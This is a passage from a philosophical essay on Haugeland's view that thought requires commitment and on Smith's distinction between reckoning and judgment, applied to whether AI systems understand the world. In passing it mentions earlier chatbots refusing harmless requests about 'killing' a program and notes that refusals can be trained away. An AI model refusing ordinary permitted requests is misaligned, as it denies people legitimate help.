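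His old phrase "giving a damn" has a narrower meaning here. In 1979 it meant caring about who one is, whereas the student need only care whether her results fit together. She could be indifferent to her own reputation and still be unable to ignore those 0.8 grams. This narrower meaning makes the later argument easier to accept and makes the caring it requires seem less exclusively human.

*Computationalism* (2011), a review of the book in which *Authentic intentionality* appeared, distinguishes three levels at which scientists, as Haugeland describes them, criticise their own work. They ask whether they carried out the experiment correctly. They also ask whether it was the right experiment and whether their techniques show what they are supposed to show. They question the theory itself only when all else fails.

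### Neptune and Vulcan

Haugeland distinguished two kinds of responsibility, and the history of astronomy illustrates both. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path Newton's laws predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that place. Then in 1859 Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's laws allowed. He again proposed an unknown planet, later called Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, but it wasn't there. In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with general relativity, a new theory of gravity that replaced Newton's.

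The search for Neptune shows what Haugeland called *ordinary* responsibility, which is caring whether theory and observation agree and working to resolve conflicts between them. It drives most research, and it usually succeeds. When it keeps failing, scientists enter what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a crisis. Haugeland thought that a crisis demands a deeper responsibility, which he called *authentic*, after Heidegger. It means facing the possibility of having to give up the whole framework. In the essay collection, the philosopher Joseph Rouse connects this with love, because someone who loves is open to being changed by what they love and doesn't only project their own needs onto it.

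Two imaginary astronomers show why thinking about planets requires this second kind of responsibility. The first defends Newton's laws no matter what, inventing another invisible planet for each failed prediction. No observation of Mercury could ever count against her belief, so she has stopped putting it at risk, much like the astrologer. The second drops the laws at the first discrepancy. She is no better off, and she would never have found Neptune. Le Verrier reasonably proposed an unseen planet both times, though Neptune existed and Vulcan didn't, and nobody has a rule for telling in advance which discrepancies an unseen planet will explain.

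Haugeland required this deeper responsibility only "at least sometimes and in some people". This is sensible, because otherwise a technician who records Mercury's position every night and never questions the theory would not be thinking about Mercury. But it is also a large concession, because if the technician's thoughts can be about Mercury partly because other people are ready to rethink the theory, we need a reason why a machine's states could not be about Mercury in the same way.

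### Can a computer refuse?

In a separate argument about machines, Haugeland told Pagondiotis that people can choose whether to follow the rules they are given, but computers can't. One program can stop another from running, as when an operating system blocks an application, but the machine can't refuse to execute the highest-priority program as long as the code is well formed.

Haugeland thought that distinguishing what one ought to do from what one is told to do is a matter of "standing up and deciding who one is". He considered this ability the deepest essence of humanity and was quite confident that computational machines could not have it. He called the idea that a person who refuses an order on grounds of conscience is just obeying a higher-priority rule "absurd, and even vile".

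His indignation is understandable, but it isn't an argument. Dietrich (1990), in an earlier article also called *Computationalism*, defended the hypothesis that cognition is the computation of functions. If he is right, a refusal of conscience is also a computation, and calling it one does not diminish it. *Machine Intentions* examines the philosopher Lynne Baker's argument that machines cannot be agents in their own right because they lack an irreducible first-person perspective. But whether a machine could have such a perspective is as disputed as whether it could decide who to be.

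Haugeland himself gave the best objection earlier in the same interview. Searle's man in the Chinese room does the work of a computer's processor. Haugeland replied that the man's ignorance of Chinese was irrelevant, because nobody had ever suggested that the processor would understand Chinese, only hoped that the whole system would. By the same reasoning, a processor's inability to refuse its instructions doesn't show that the whole system can't refuse, since people can refuse things even though their neurons can't.

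So we should look at whole systems. If a user tells a current LLM to explain how to make a nerve agent, it will normally decline, because its developers have trained it on examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies, which makes refusals more probable in such cases. The hardware still performs every multiplication the software specifies, but the system as a whole doesn't do what the user told it to do. If Haugeland meant that computers can only do what their users tell them, he was wrong.

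The refusal could be more than a higher-priority rule, which is how he might describe it, even though the developers put it there. A pharmacist who turns away a forged prescription also learned to do this in training, and it is still her decision. How she handles cases that her training didn't anticipate seems to matter more, such as whether she can tell a smudged signature from a forged one. Some earlier chatbots refused to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program, apparently because of that word. A model that answers this question and still declines the one about the nerve agent is responding to what the request is for, which is closer to what the pharmacist does.

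The pharmacist can also come to believe that a rule of her profession is wrong. She may campaign against it, break it and accept the penalty, or leave, and she will live with that choice afterwards. Developers can often remove a model's refusals with a little further training. This isn't decisive, since drugs and brain injuries can change what people refuse to do. But a refusal alone wouldn't show that a model has decided who to be. We would want to see it notice that one of its own standards was giving bad results, and keep or revise that standard for reasons it could defend.

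Haugeland's main argument would hold even if this one failed. It requires a thinker to refuse to tolerate *conflicts in what they have found*, which is different from refusing orders. The chemistry student could be thoroughly obedient and still insist on finding the missing 0.8 grams. The two arguments overlap only in a crisis, when a thinker may have to give up the standard they have relied on most. A system that could never revise its most basic standards would be like the astronomer who keeps inventing planets.

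### Are the standards only conventions?

Jackman accepts that error requires standards as well as powers of recognition, but he objects that Haugeland treated the standards as beyond correction. Haugeland wrote that "to modify or repair the constitutive skills is to change the game itself". This is true of chess, where people who let bishops move sideways are playing a different game. Jackman denies that it is true of our attempts to understand the world, where we may discover that we had the rules wrong.

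Jackman borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Hilary Putnam in which we discover that all the things we call cats have always been robots. One of our standards for cats is that they are animals, so Haugeland's account seems to require us to conclude that there had never been any cats. Jackman thinks we would instead say that cats had turned out to be robots and that we had been wrong about them.

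The history of science raises the same problem. Haugeland endorsed Kuhn's remark that supporters of rival paradigms work in different worlds, because he thought different standards make for different objects. But Mercury was the same planet before and after general relativity replaced Newton's theory in 1915, and astronomers had been wrong about that planet as well as about gravity. Jackman adds that if the standards of Aristotle's followers had fixed what they were talking about, they would have been describing an elaborate fantasy and not the stones that fell around them.

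Haugeland suggested that being rational is part of what it is to have beliefs, just as being governed by the rules of chess is part of what it is to be a rook. But nearly everyone has some beliefs that contradict each other, and we criticise people for this without doubting that they have beliefs.

Haugeland had part of an answer. He insisted that making sense of objects "is not free", because people can't make a set of standards work just by agreeing on it. Astronomers couldn't have made the planet Vulcan exist by agreeing that it did, the way a country can decide to drive on the left. He also said that scientists may have to repair their standards as well as their observations, so his standards are not mere conventions. This doesn't help with the cats, though, because it still implies that when a standard fails, its objects don't exist.

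I think he should have given that part up, and he would have lost little by doing so. Jackman wants the standards to be open to correction, as observations are. But Jackman agrees that people must be committed to them, since otherwise they would drop a standard whenever it caused trouble and could never seriously question an observation. So his version still requires commitment, but the commitment is to finding out how things are, and people's current standards are their best attempt so far.

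Bennett Helm, another contributor to the collection, worries that a committed individual could still escape criticism. Someone who loses at chess could say he is committed to different rules, under which he won. Helm's remedy, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is that we must be "answerable to each other". *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World*, which draws on Haugeland's work, also argues that rules have a social dimension. This seems right, and it needn't make the community infallible, as the village is about its greetings, because colleagues can make the student weigh the flask again without deciding what the scale will show.

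### Must all thinkers be like scientists?

Haugeland used science as his main example because people have studied it so thoroughly, and he was convinced he could make the same case for common sense. The review of *Computationalism* objects that science has its elaborate checks precisely because people don't normally acquire knowledge that way. It gives the immune system as an extreme example. Antibodies match the germs they fight because of biological selection, not by accident or through anybody's investigation. The reviewer also asks why nobody could program a machine to carry out scientists' checks.

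The immune system is a weaker objection than it looks. Antibodies that attack harmless pollen cause hay fever, but whether they are mistaken *about* pollen is the same question that the yellow butterfly raised. Common sense is also more like science than the reviewer allows. Someone who finds the milk missing from the fridge asks who drank it and never considers that milk might simply vanish. The question about programming is harder to answer. If a machine tracked down its own errors as persistently as a good scientist does, Haugeland would have to explain what its checking lacked.

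Neuroscience suggests how a physical system could come to have standards without anyone adopting them. Brains evolve and develop in surroundings with stable statistical patterns, and sensory systems come to reflect those patterns. For example, solid things usually persist when they pass out of sight. A brain that expects this has something like a constitutive standard for objects, and will register a sudden disappearance as an anomaly. Haugeland could object that expecting something is not the same as being committed to it. The neuroscientific answer is that people can also consciously represent their own representations, which would let them take up and examine standards their brains were already using.

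This may well explain what makes commitment possible. Haugeland could accept it, since he never claimed that people were more than physical. But it doesn't explain why a person *ought* to go back and check the flask, rather than just being disposed to. It also gives little support to the view that machines can't be committed, because language models also acquire their expectations from statistical patterns.

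### Frogs and infants

The most obvious problem with Haugeland's view is what it implies about animals. In 2002 he classed the states of animals and robots as "ersatz" intentionality, which only looks like the real thing. Yet a dog that digs where it buried a bone certainly seems to be thinking about the bone.

Early researchers found cells in the frog's eye that respond to small dark spots, and nicknamed them "bug detectors". Later work showed that frogs respond to an object's real size, not the size of its image in the eye. They snap at a small thing close by, even though its image is large, and usually ignore a big thing far away. The philosopher Tyler Burge argues that mechanisms of this kind are enough for genuine perception, which can be accurate or inaccurate.

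Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, use Haugeland's ideas to argue against Burge that constancy mechanisms are not enough for perception. Shivering has the function of indicating that the body is too cold, and it can misfire, but Burge himself doesn't count it as perception. Adams and Maher can't see why responding to something further away should make the difference. In their view, a system is subject to a norm in its own right only if it can change its own behaviour when it fails to meet that norm. A man who thinks he should shut his mouth can do so himself, whereas a window that should be shut needs somebody else to shut it.

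This test is clearer than talk of commitment, but it doesn't include and exclude the same things. A rat that falls ill after eating an unfamiliar food will avoid that food in future, so it seems to pass, at least in a simple way. A program that compares its predictions with what happens and adjusts itself when they fail might pass too. If changing one's own behaviour after a failure is enough, some animals and machines already qualify. If it isn't, Haugeland's defenders have to say what more is needed without simply repeating that people care.

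Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, argues that animals can have reasons of their own in particular contexts, and can make mistakes about them, without full conceptual abilities. Carl Sachs, whose work is discussed in Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, proposes two kinds of intentionality, one that belongs to language and reasoning and a bodily kind that animals have. Haugeland could accept a division like this, since in the interview he claimed only that responsibility is necessary for the kind of original intentionality that, as far as we know, is distinctive of humans. But then commitment would not be necessary for every kind of intentionality, and a machine without it might still have thoughts about the world as a dog does.

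Infants are a harder case, because they are human and will one day be responsible. A ten-month-old who sees a toy disappear under a cloth may pull the cloth away to get it. She seems to be thinking about the toy, but she isn't committed to any standard for toys. Haugeland could point out that she will be, but a commitment she makes later can't explain what she is reaching for now.

He would do better to say that commitment develops gradually. Parents correct a toddler who calls a cat a dog long before she can take responsibility for getting the difference right. At first she only changes the word. Later she looks again at the animal, and eventually she corrects her parents. Her words don't start to be about cats on any single day. If children gradually learn to take responsibility for what they say, with a lot of help, we can't rule out in advance that something else could too.

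## How does Smith distinguish reckoning from judgment?

Haugeland's examples start with things already picked out, such as a bishop, a flask or the planet Mercury. Smith asked how anyone comes to pick them out. He considered picking things out the most important work that intelligence does, and he thought AI researchers had taken it for granted. His distinction between reckoning and judgment came from his answer.

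### How many islands are in the bay?

In his 2019 book, Smith used Georgian Bay, Ontario, to argue against thinking of the world as a collection of ready-made objects. The London Review of Books' *Insanely complicated, hopelessly inadequate* describes his comparison of a map of the bay with an aerial photograph. On the map, each island has a clear outline, so the islands are easy to count. The photograph also shows the rock under the water, which makes it hard to say where an island stops or exactly how many there are.

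Suppose a surveyor counting islands includes only rocks more than ten metres across and gets 40. If she includes everything over a metre, she may get 300, and if she includes every stone that breaks the surface, the total will change with the waves. Two of her 40 islands may also be the ends of a single ridge, joined by a ledge just below the surface. Which count she should use depends on what she wants it for. Someone steering a trawler has to treat the ledge as part of the island, while someone in a kayak can paddle over it.

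Smith calls what the surveyor, the skipper and the kayaker are doing *registration*. To register the world is to "find intelligible, conceptualize and categorize" it in order to think and talk about it and pursue one's projects. In the Scientific American article *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, Smith (2019) explained that how people do this depends partly on their interests, culture and communities. But they can't register things any way they like, since a skipper who leaves out the ledge will hit it.

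The idea comes from his earlier book *On the Origin of Objects* (1996). In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, Melanie Mitchell quotes Smith's question in that book about what must be true of a system for it "to register an object as an object in the world". She says the question makes no sense at first. Realists hold that the world exists independently of us, while constructivists hold that objects are human constructs. Smith thought each side was partly right. For example, a rock formation exists before anyone surveys it, but nothing in the rock determines whether it counts as one island or two.

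Philosophers usually say that a word like "island" is vague. Smith thought the label "almost completely inappropriate", because the difficulty comes from the world having far more detail than our concepts can capture. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since someone who calls "island" vague can agree that every stone in the bay has a definite position. The example also takes rock and water for granted, though somebody had to register those too, so it shows that one concept fits the bay loosely, not that there are no objects until somebody registers them. But Smith's argument about AI depends only on the more modest point, because a machine that has to find its way around the bay must somehow get from the photograph to the map.

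### Starting from the map, starting from the photograph

GOFAI programmers, whose approach Smith called the first wave, started from a representation of the world. They assumed the world consisted of what Smith calls "discrete, well-defined, mesoscale objects exemplifying properties and standing in unambiguous relations" (quoted in Keer, 2022, *Let’s try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*). "Mesoscale" means middle-sized, like cups and cats. If the world were like that, a program could have one symbol for each thing and reason from those symbols by logic.

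The London Review of Books gives a medical example of how this goes wrong. A standard terminology for patient records classes arteries as soft tissue, which is reasonable if soft tissue means anything except bone. An aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery, is a disorder of an artery, so it counts as a disorder of soft tissue, in the same broad class as a sprained ankle. The inference is valid, but doctors don't think of aneurysms that way.

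Elliott Hauser's review, also called *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, mentions a worse case, a program that might suggest boiling a patient's kidney because that would kill an infection in it. The programmers could add a rule against killing the patient, but each new rule fixes only the mistakes that somebody has thought of. In Smith's terms, these systems registered only what people had already registered, not the world itself.

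Neural networks, the second wave, start from something closer to the photograph. Smith contrasted them with GOFAI programs by the kind of inference each makes. A GOFAI program takes many steps and uses a few facts that bear strongly on one another, such as "Socrates is a man" and "all men are mortal". A network takes few steps but combines a vast number of variables, each of which reveals almost nothing. A single pixel is hardly evidence that a photograph shows a cat, but a million can be enough to tell. A network that reads X-rays can also retain a tumour's density, contrast and shape, any of which might affect the choice of drug. A GOFAI program would have only the words "lung cancer".

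Smith took the success of the second wave of AI as evidence about what the world is like. In the abstract of a University of Toronto talk, *Effing the ineffable*, he said that machine learning supports a view of the world as "stupefyingly rich", as opposed to the classical picture of objects with properties. The evidence is suggestive but fairly weak. GOFAI also had trouble finding the relevant fact among thousands, and its programmers had far less data and computing power. And cats could exist as objects in the world even though they are hard to define in pixels.

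Users often discard the extra detail by making the network output a one-word label or a credit score. Hauser calls this "conceptual collapse", and it made Smith sceptical of attempts to have AI systems explain their decisions, because an explanation in ordinary words would leave out much of the detail that produced the decision.

Smith conceded in Scientific American that some second-wave systems, such as those that play games, were learning to register, or find categories, on their own, while others copied labels like "stop sign" and "ocelot" that people had supplied. But people have already divided a board game into squares and pieces, so even a brilliant player hasn't shown how a creature could come to find objects in a world that nobody had divided up for it. Smith also discussed the "4E" movement, whose members held that thinking is embodied, embedded, extended and enacted, and so depends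 on a body and its surroundings. He thought this was important but not enough, because people can also think about things that aren't affecting them at the moment.

### Two definitions

Smith defined reckoning as the manipulation of representations, along with other "intentionally and semantically interpretable behavior", in systems that can't understand what their representations are about. Such systems are incapable of "holding the content of their representations to account", and they "do not authentically engage" with whether the world is the way they represent it. The definition applies however clever the system is, and whether people wrote its rules or it learned them, so it covers both the farmer's adding table and a neural network.

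Smith's definition of reckoning includes a lack of understanding, so classifying a system as reckoning can't be evidence that it doesn't understand. Someone who says a chatbot is "only reckoning" is claiming that it doesn't understand, and still has to give a reason to believe that.

Smith defines judgment as a form of "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and says it must be "appropriate to the situation in which it is deployed". He also describes it as understanding that is "capable of taking objects to be objects", that "knows the difference ...", and that defers to reality when the two conflict.

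He illustrated this with a cup of coffee. If the cup on his desk seemed to leap two inches into the air by itself, he would not believe it. He would suspect that he had blinked, that somebody had knocked the desk or that an earthquake had begun. Haugeland's chess player reasons similarly when she finds her bishop on the wrong colour. But Smith gave more weight to the possibility that the fault lies in how he had registered the situation, so that he needs different categories and not just a second look. The surveyor's list of 40 islands may serve her well for years, until someone asks her where to lay a cable and she has to think about ridges instead. Smith held that no set of categories suits every purpose, so a person with judgment has to keep checking whether the current ones suit the purpose at hand.

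### Being fair without being indifferent

Smith held that thought which gives a damn should also be dispassionate, by which he meant fair and open-minded. He called the combination a "dispassionate passion". Suppose a doctor is looking at a scan to see whether her patient's tumour has shrunk. Because she badly wants it to have shrunk, she measures it twice and asks a colleague who doesn't know the patient to measure it too. A coin toss is also impartial, but it would be a bad way to decide whether to continue the treatment. The doctor is fair because she cares more about finding the right answer than about getting the one she would like.

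For this reason Smith rejected what he called "any standard divide" between reason and emotion, in which reason is uncommitted and only feelings move us to act. He wanted to use "rationality" for all successful reasoning, including the kind that logic doesn't capture. Keer hesitates to use the word so broadly because she still wants a term for formal, systematic thinking. Her concern is about vocabulary. Smith seems right about the substance, since someone who didn't care whether the tumour had shrunk would have no reason to measure it a second time.

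However, the doctor's example supports only caring about getting things right. Smith's definition also requires *ethical* commitment, and for this he drew on another tradition. He wrote that "judgment is something like phronesis", the ancient Greek word for practical wisdom, and that it involves prudence and even virtue. We say that someone lacks this kind of judgment when they fail to consider the consequences, or justice and humanity.

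Smith explained the point with childcare. A child left in charge of a toddler might allow a catastrophe and then protest, "But I did everything you said!" The parents' instructions may have covered meals, bedtime and the stove, but not the neighbour's pond. An adult with good sense would keep the toddler away from the pond anyway, and no list of instructions, however long, could replace that good sense. Aristotle thought prudence takes experience of particular cases, so young people can be excellent at geometry without being prudent.

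Aristotle also thought that such qualities go together, observing in Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that we credit the same people with judgment, discernment, prudence and understanding. Smith's definition of judgment depends on a similar connection, because it includes both understanding what objects are and acting well.

### The careful poisoner

A person can take objects to be objects and still be foolish. A man who bets the rent on a horse may understand what money is, what a horse is and how the race might turn out. When the horse loses, he doesn't mistake his hopes for the result.

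A poisoner is a harder case for Smith, because her thinking is good. She finds out how much her victim weighs, notices that the label on the bottle doesn't match the smell, and tests the contents before relying on them. She cares very much whether she is right, and she changes her plan when the evidence goes against her. She does as well as the chemistry student with the flask in everything Haugeland asked for in his later work, but she has no concern for the person she is about to kill.

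Smith could say that she has registered her victim badly, since she treats a person as an obstacle. This reply works for some kinds of wrongdoing. Hauser asks whether racism and sexism might be cases of conceptual collapse, and a bigot who sees only a category does seem to miss most of what there is to notice about a person. But some cruelty requires close attention to the victim. A blackmailer who chooses the one secret a man could not bear his daughter to learn has noticed more about him than most of the man's friends have.

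A better reply is that judgment is an ideal. Smith called it a standard to which human thinking should aspire, and he knew that people often fall short of it. On this reading, the gambler and the poisoner are capable of judgment but use it badly. Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, considers Smith's conception highly idealised and demanding even for human beings, which is a problem if it is also supposed to separate people from machines. If most of us often fail the test of wisdom, it can't show that we think and computers don't. The test that separates us from computers is the less demanding one of taking objects to be objects, which the poisoner passes.

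Goodness and truthfulness are easy to confuse. Schrier (2021), in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, explains judgment by contrasting a program that labels some pixels "cat" with an agent that refuses to apply the label because the cat would then end up on the dinner menu. The refusal might be kind, but it isn't truthful, because the animal is still a cat. An agent that deferred to the world would say so and then object to cooking it.

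Smith uses the single word "judgment" for both care about the facts and decency. Separate terms would be clearer, because the single word makes it hard to describe a machine that has only one of these qualities. A machine might become scrupulous about the facts without becoming decent, or it might give humane advice without understanding what the advice was about.

### Two scales instead of one

In the abstract of the University of Copenhagen's 2019 talk *Reckoning and Judgment*, Smith called reckoning and judgment two *kinds* of intelligence. But much of what he said about judgment suggests that people have it to different degrees. He said that it takes experience, that we try to instil it in children, and that adults vary in how much they have. In Brocklehurst's interview, *Brian Cantwell Smith on what alarms him*, he warned against assuming that people already do their tasks well, and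 gave driving as an example. Schrier reports that Smith thinks all living creatures have some commitment to the world, however simple their reckoning, because their mistakes can kill them.

These remarks fit together if we treat reckoning and commitment as two separate scales. A limpet would be low on reckoning but have some commitment, since it can die if it loosens its grip at the wrong moment. A chess program would be high on reckoning and have no commitment. On this view, making a program cleverer doesn't make it more committed, which preserves Smith's claim that more data and computing power won't produce judgment. But a machine could still have a little commitment, as the limpet does, so we should ask how much it has. Smith left room for this, since he never held that being artificial was the obstacle.

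Pamuk suspects that the standard for intelligence has shifted as machines have improved. She notes that feats of mental arithmetic once counted as a sign of genius, but people began to dismiss calculation as mindless once machines could do it. In the 1920s, experts asked to define intelligence mentioned abstract thinking, problem solving and the capacity to learn, all of which AI now displays to an impressive degree. Her history should make us wary of any definition that happens to exclude the latest machines. But it is less damaging to Smith than to some others, because Haugeland was already complaining in 1979, when computers could do very little, that they don't give a damn.

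She also points out that Smith assumes an existentialist view of ethics without defending it. For a utilitarian, who thinks the right action has the best total consequences, acting well is a problem of maximisation, and a machine might be better at it than we are. An early talk abstract by Smith (University of Toronto Centre for Ethics, *Ethics of AI*, 2017) suggests how he would respond. In it, he distinguished ethical consequence from ethical deliberation and said that only deliberation needs full judgment. A sprinkler system, for example, can save lives without deliberating. Even a utilitarian has to decide whose welfare to include and what counts as a harm before calculating, and these are questions of registration. But a utilitarian could accept that and still let a machine do the calculation.

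### A mechanism, or a name for what is missing?

Lucy Keer, who writes a blog on physics and philosophy, found Smith's books rewarding and disorienting. She couldn't tell whether she was reading a sketch of a specific mechanism or something closer to "insert future theory here". Some parts are quite specific, such as the point that a representation must let a system deal with things beyond its immediate causal reach. Other parts, such as what it takes to treat an object *as* an object, are much vaguer, and there "judgment" also takes on its everyday associations with wisdom and virtue.

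David Chapman, who also writes on these subjects, commented on Keer's review and said he hadn't read the book. He guessed that Smith's main observation was that we have no clear idea what "actually caring about the world" could mean, although a system can't have original intentionality without it, and no AI system has it. Chapman had little to add and suspected that Smith didn't either, but he thought the point was so important that it might deserve a book anyway.

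It can be useful to recognize that something is missing before anyone knows what it is. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave oranges and lemons to sailors with scurvy, and they recovered, nearly two centuries before chemists identified vitamin C. Lind didn't know what the sailors' diet lacked, but he could tell from their recovery that he had supplied it. Smith describes a person with judgment vividly, but his definitions don't specify what we should measure to test an engineer's claim to have built a system with judgment.

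*The Biomimetic Architecture of Software 4.0* (2026), an engineering proposal, tries to satisfy Smith's distinction with a design in which people set the goals and limits, a neural network does the reckoning, and the software continually checks its own structure against those limits. Judgment is supposed to arise from the whole arrangement, when "human-borne stakes" are bound to the network's reckoning. But if humans bear the stakes, nothing matters to the software, and Smith required that the difference between right and wrong "must matter, to it", the system. The design therefore fails his test, though it may still be a sensible way to build software. Smith's account identifies what the design lacks but doesn't explain how to add it.

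### What language models inherit

Smith wrote the book before ChatGPT. The University of Toronto's obituary says he acknowledged the startling results of LLMs but maintained that judgment comes from a relationship to the world that machines don't have. His last book, *Computational Reflections*, a critique of the philosophical foundations of computing, came out in May 2026, after his death. In an endorsement, the computer scientist Terry Winograd applies its argument to generative AI, which he says produces "coherent hallucinations from tokens" and doesn't represent lived meaning.

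At a symposium in Smith's memory in February 2026, the AI and consciousness researcher Güven Güzeldere said he saw LLMs as confirming Smith's critique rather than overcoming it, according to the University of Toronto's *Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher at heart* (2026). Smith had written in 2019 that no approach to AI had "even begun to wrestle with" what building judgment would involve, and Mitchell said at the symposium that this remains true. Speakers at a memorial are unlikely to argue against the person being remembered, so her reasons matter more than the fact that they agreed with him.

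One of her reasons is that LLMs can't reliably deal with situations their training didn't cover. She illustrates this with a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. He opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. Better performance by LLMs could refute this claim. Another reason is that a chatbot has no self for which anything is at stake. She offers this as her own view, and no test score could refute it.

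*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a related argument. It contrasts human judgments, which are shaped by real stakes, with an LLM's "judgment", which is only a set of probabilities for the next word. It adds that the model can defend a judgment only by producing more plausible text. But a person asked to defend a judgment also produces more words. The doctor differs from the model in that she can go back to the scan, and would be troubled to find she had misread it.

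Mitchell points out that LLMs inherit their registrations from the people who wrote their training text, which makes Smith's complaint about GOFAI "excruciatingly true" of them too. A model trained on text never has to get from the photograph of Georgian Bay to the map, because it starts with sentences about islands.

This is right about where the categories came from, but LLMs have inherited far more than GOFAI programs did. Programmers gave a GOFAI system a single, consistent scheme. Text about the bay includes sailing directions, kayaking guides, geological surveys and disputes over who owns which rock, and these divide up the same water differently. A model that has learned from all of them can give a kayaker and a trawler skipper different answers, which is at least part of what Smith meant by suiting the situation. It can't learn from text about a ledge that nobody has described. A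 model connected to a sonar might find the ledge, but for Smith this would still be reckoning unless it mattered to the model whether the ledge was really there.

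## Can a system understand its model of the world as a model?

A sonar reading helps correct a chart only if something treats the chart as a representation that can differ from the bay. AI researchers use the term "world model" for internal states that mirror part of the world and guide a system's outputs. A system could have a world model without understanding it as a model.

A system may do four things that are easy to confuse: have states that mirror the world, use those states, represent that they may be wrong, and correct them because being wrong matters to it. Many robot vacuum cleaners, for example, build a floor plan as they work. If the sofa is by the window, the robot marks the matching cells of the plan as blocked, so the plan mirrors the room. The robot also uses the plan to steer. If no part of its software read the plan, the plan would still mirror the room, but the robot wouldn't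 be using it.

The software may also store the probability that each cell is blocked, such as 0.9 where the robot has often met the sofa and 0.5 where it hasn't been lately. This is a limited kind of doubt. The robot can represent that a blocked cell may be free, but not that the thing in the hall is a sleeping cat, or that "blocked" and "free" are poor categories for cats. When the robot bumps into a chair that someone has moved, it corrects its floor plan, but only its owner cares about the error.

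### The stick in the drive

Smith used a simpler machine to show what is missing, in a passage quoted in *Let’s try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*. A user clicks a button to make a computer copy a file to the USB stick in slot A. Just before the copying starts, a trickster swaps the stick for another. The computer copies the file to the trickster's stick.

Smith's complaint was that the computer "has no resources with which to comprehend the situation as different", not that it made a mistake, since people fall for swaps too. The computer works with the description "what is in the drive", which fits whatever is there, just as "the tallest person in the room" fits someone new when a basketball player walks in. The user meant one particular stick, which is now in the trickster's pocket. Her thought is still about that stick, although she doesn't know where it is, whereas nothing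 in the computer is about it.

Checking the stick's serial number would let the computer catch a careless trickster, but a careful one would put the same number on the wrong stick. "The stick with serial number 4471" is also a description, and the wrong stick would then fit it. Smith's point was that there might be no difference the computer could detect at the moment of copying.

But in that case the user couldn't detect a difference either. Her advantage is that she can reason about a possible swap and act on it. If a colleague tells her an hour later that a stranger was at her desk, she can work out that she may have copied the file to the wrong stick, even though everything looked right. She can also look for her own stick, because it must still be somewhere after leaving the drive, whereas a description may no longer fit anything. This is part of what Smith meant by holding objects accountable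 to being in the world.

Smith thought representation exists to let us deal with "that which outstrips immediate causal coupling", meaning things that are not affecting us at the moment. He added that it works through a vast network of social practices. The user can keep track of her stick partly because people label their belongings and tell each other what they saw.

The example shows the limits of a copy command better than it shows the limits of computers. Suppose an LLM is asked to copy the file and can read the system's log, which shows that the drive was empty for two seconds. It could tell the user that this may be a different stick and ask them to check before it copies anything. That would be a way to distinguish the stick from whatever is in the drive and act on the difference.

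### Why a camera and a body are not enough

A camera above the slot would show the trickster's hand, and more sensors would detect more tricks. But a sensor responds only to what reaches it, whereas people can also think about last week's meeting or a bridge that nobody has built yet. This is why Smith found the 4E movement's emphasis on bodies and surroundings insufficient.

Schrier reads Smith differently, suggesting that AI may lack "a body to suffer the consequences" rather than brains. Smith gives this reading some support in Scientific American, where he wrote that a system with judgment must face "real-world threats to which the system is vulnerable". But a body would only give AI something to lose. A limpet also has something to lose, but it presumably doesn't wonder where a neighbouring limpet has gone after a wave carries it off.

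### Treating the world as the authority

Suppose an official's register lists a man as dead, and he comes to the counter to complain. The official agrees that registers sometimes contain errors, but asks him for a certificate proving he is alive. She can represent that the register may be wrong, but she still treats it as the authority. She lacks what Smith called deference, which means treating the world, not one's representation of it, as the authority when the two disagree.

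Deferring to the world is different from believing the latest input. Some robot vacuums won't cross a black rug because their stair-detecting sensors read a dark surface as a drop. A robot that trusts this reading is deferring to its sensor rather than to the floor. When Smith imagined his coffee cup leaping into the air, he distrusted his eyes. Either what we see now or what we believed before can be wrong, and we have no direct way to tell which.

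We can only ever compare one representation with another, but deference is still possible because some comparisons give the world more chance to affect the result. The official could look up from the register and talk to the man. The robot could edge onto the rug slowly and find that its wheels were still on the floor. Both would be seeking evidence that could contradict their assumptions and taking it into account.

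Smith also wanted deference to extend to the categories themselves. Probabilities for blocked and free cells don't help with this, because they only represent uncertainty about which of the robot's two categories a cell belongs to, not about whether those categories are the right ones.

### Why a knower has to know that it is one

Smith also held that nothing can take an object to be an object until it "takes itself to be a knower", as quoted in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*. The coffee cup example suggests why, because Smith could suspect that he had blinked only if he thought of himself as an observer whose looking could go wrong. Otherwise, he could only conclude that the cup had moved.

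Navigators face the same problem with compasses. The iron in a ship pulls its compass away from north by an amount that depends on the ship's heading. So navigators measure the error on each heading, write it on a card and use the card to correct their readings. A navigator who forgot about the iron might conclude that a lighthouse was in the wrong place when the error was in her compass.

Smith's wording of the demand seems too strong, though. A dog that loses a scent will circle until it finds it again, and it probably has no view of itself as a knower. The wording is also close to circular, because the knower it describes is one that can take objects to be objects. A weaker and more plausible claim is that a system has to keep track of where it is and how it tends to go wrong in order to tell a change in the world from a change in its own view. Animals do this to some extent, since a room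 doesn't seem to spin when they turn their heads. A computer can too, by applying the navigator's card.

### A program that inspects itself

Smith worked on self-knowledge in machines when he designed the programming language 3-Lisp, long before he wrote about judgment. In *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp*, Smith (1984) wrote that a program that reasons about itself needs an account of itself, a vantage point from which to use that account, and a connection between the account and the program. A drunk who warns everyone about drink without realising that he is describing himself has an account but lacks this connection.

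He gave the example of a canoeist who capsizes in rapids and swims ashore to work out what went wrong. She needs to know what she was doing when the canoe turned over, because a general description of herself won't help her. Her conclusions then have to change how she paddles when she gets back in.

An ordinary program runs because another program, which Smith called the processor, carries out its instructions. The processor records what each name in the program stands for and what remains to be done after the current step. Normally the program can't access these records, but a 3-Lisp program can read them, change them and continue running with the changes. The processor is itself a program with its own processor, and so on, but Smith showed that a finite machine can run this infinite series of processors.

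Suppose a farmer writes a 3-Lisp program to add up the sheep in two fields. Halfway through, the program can pause and obtain these records:

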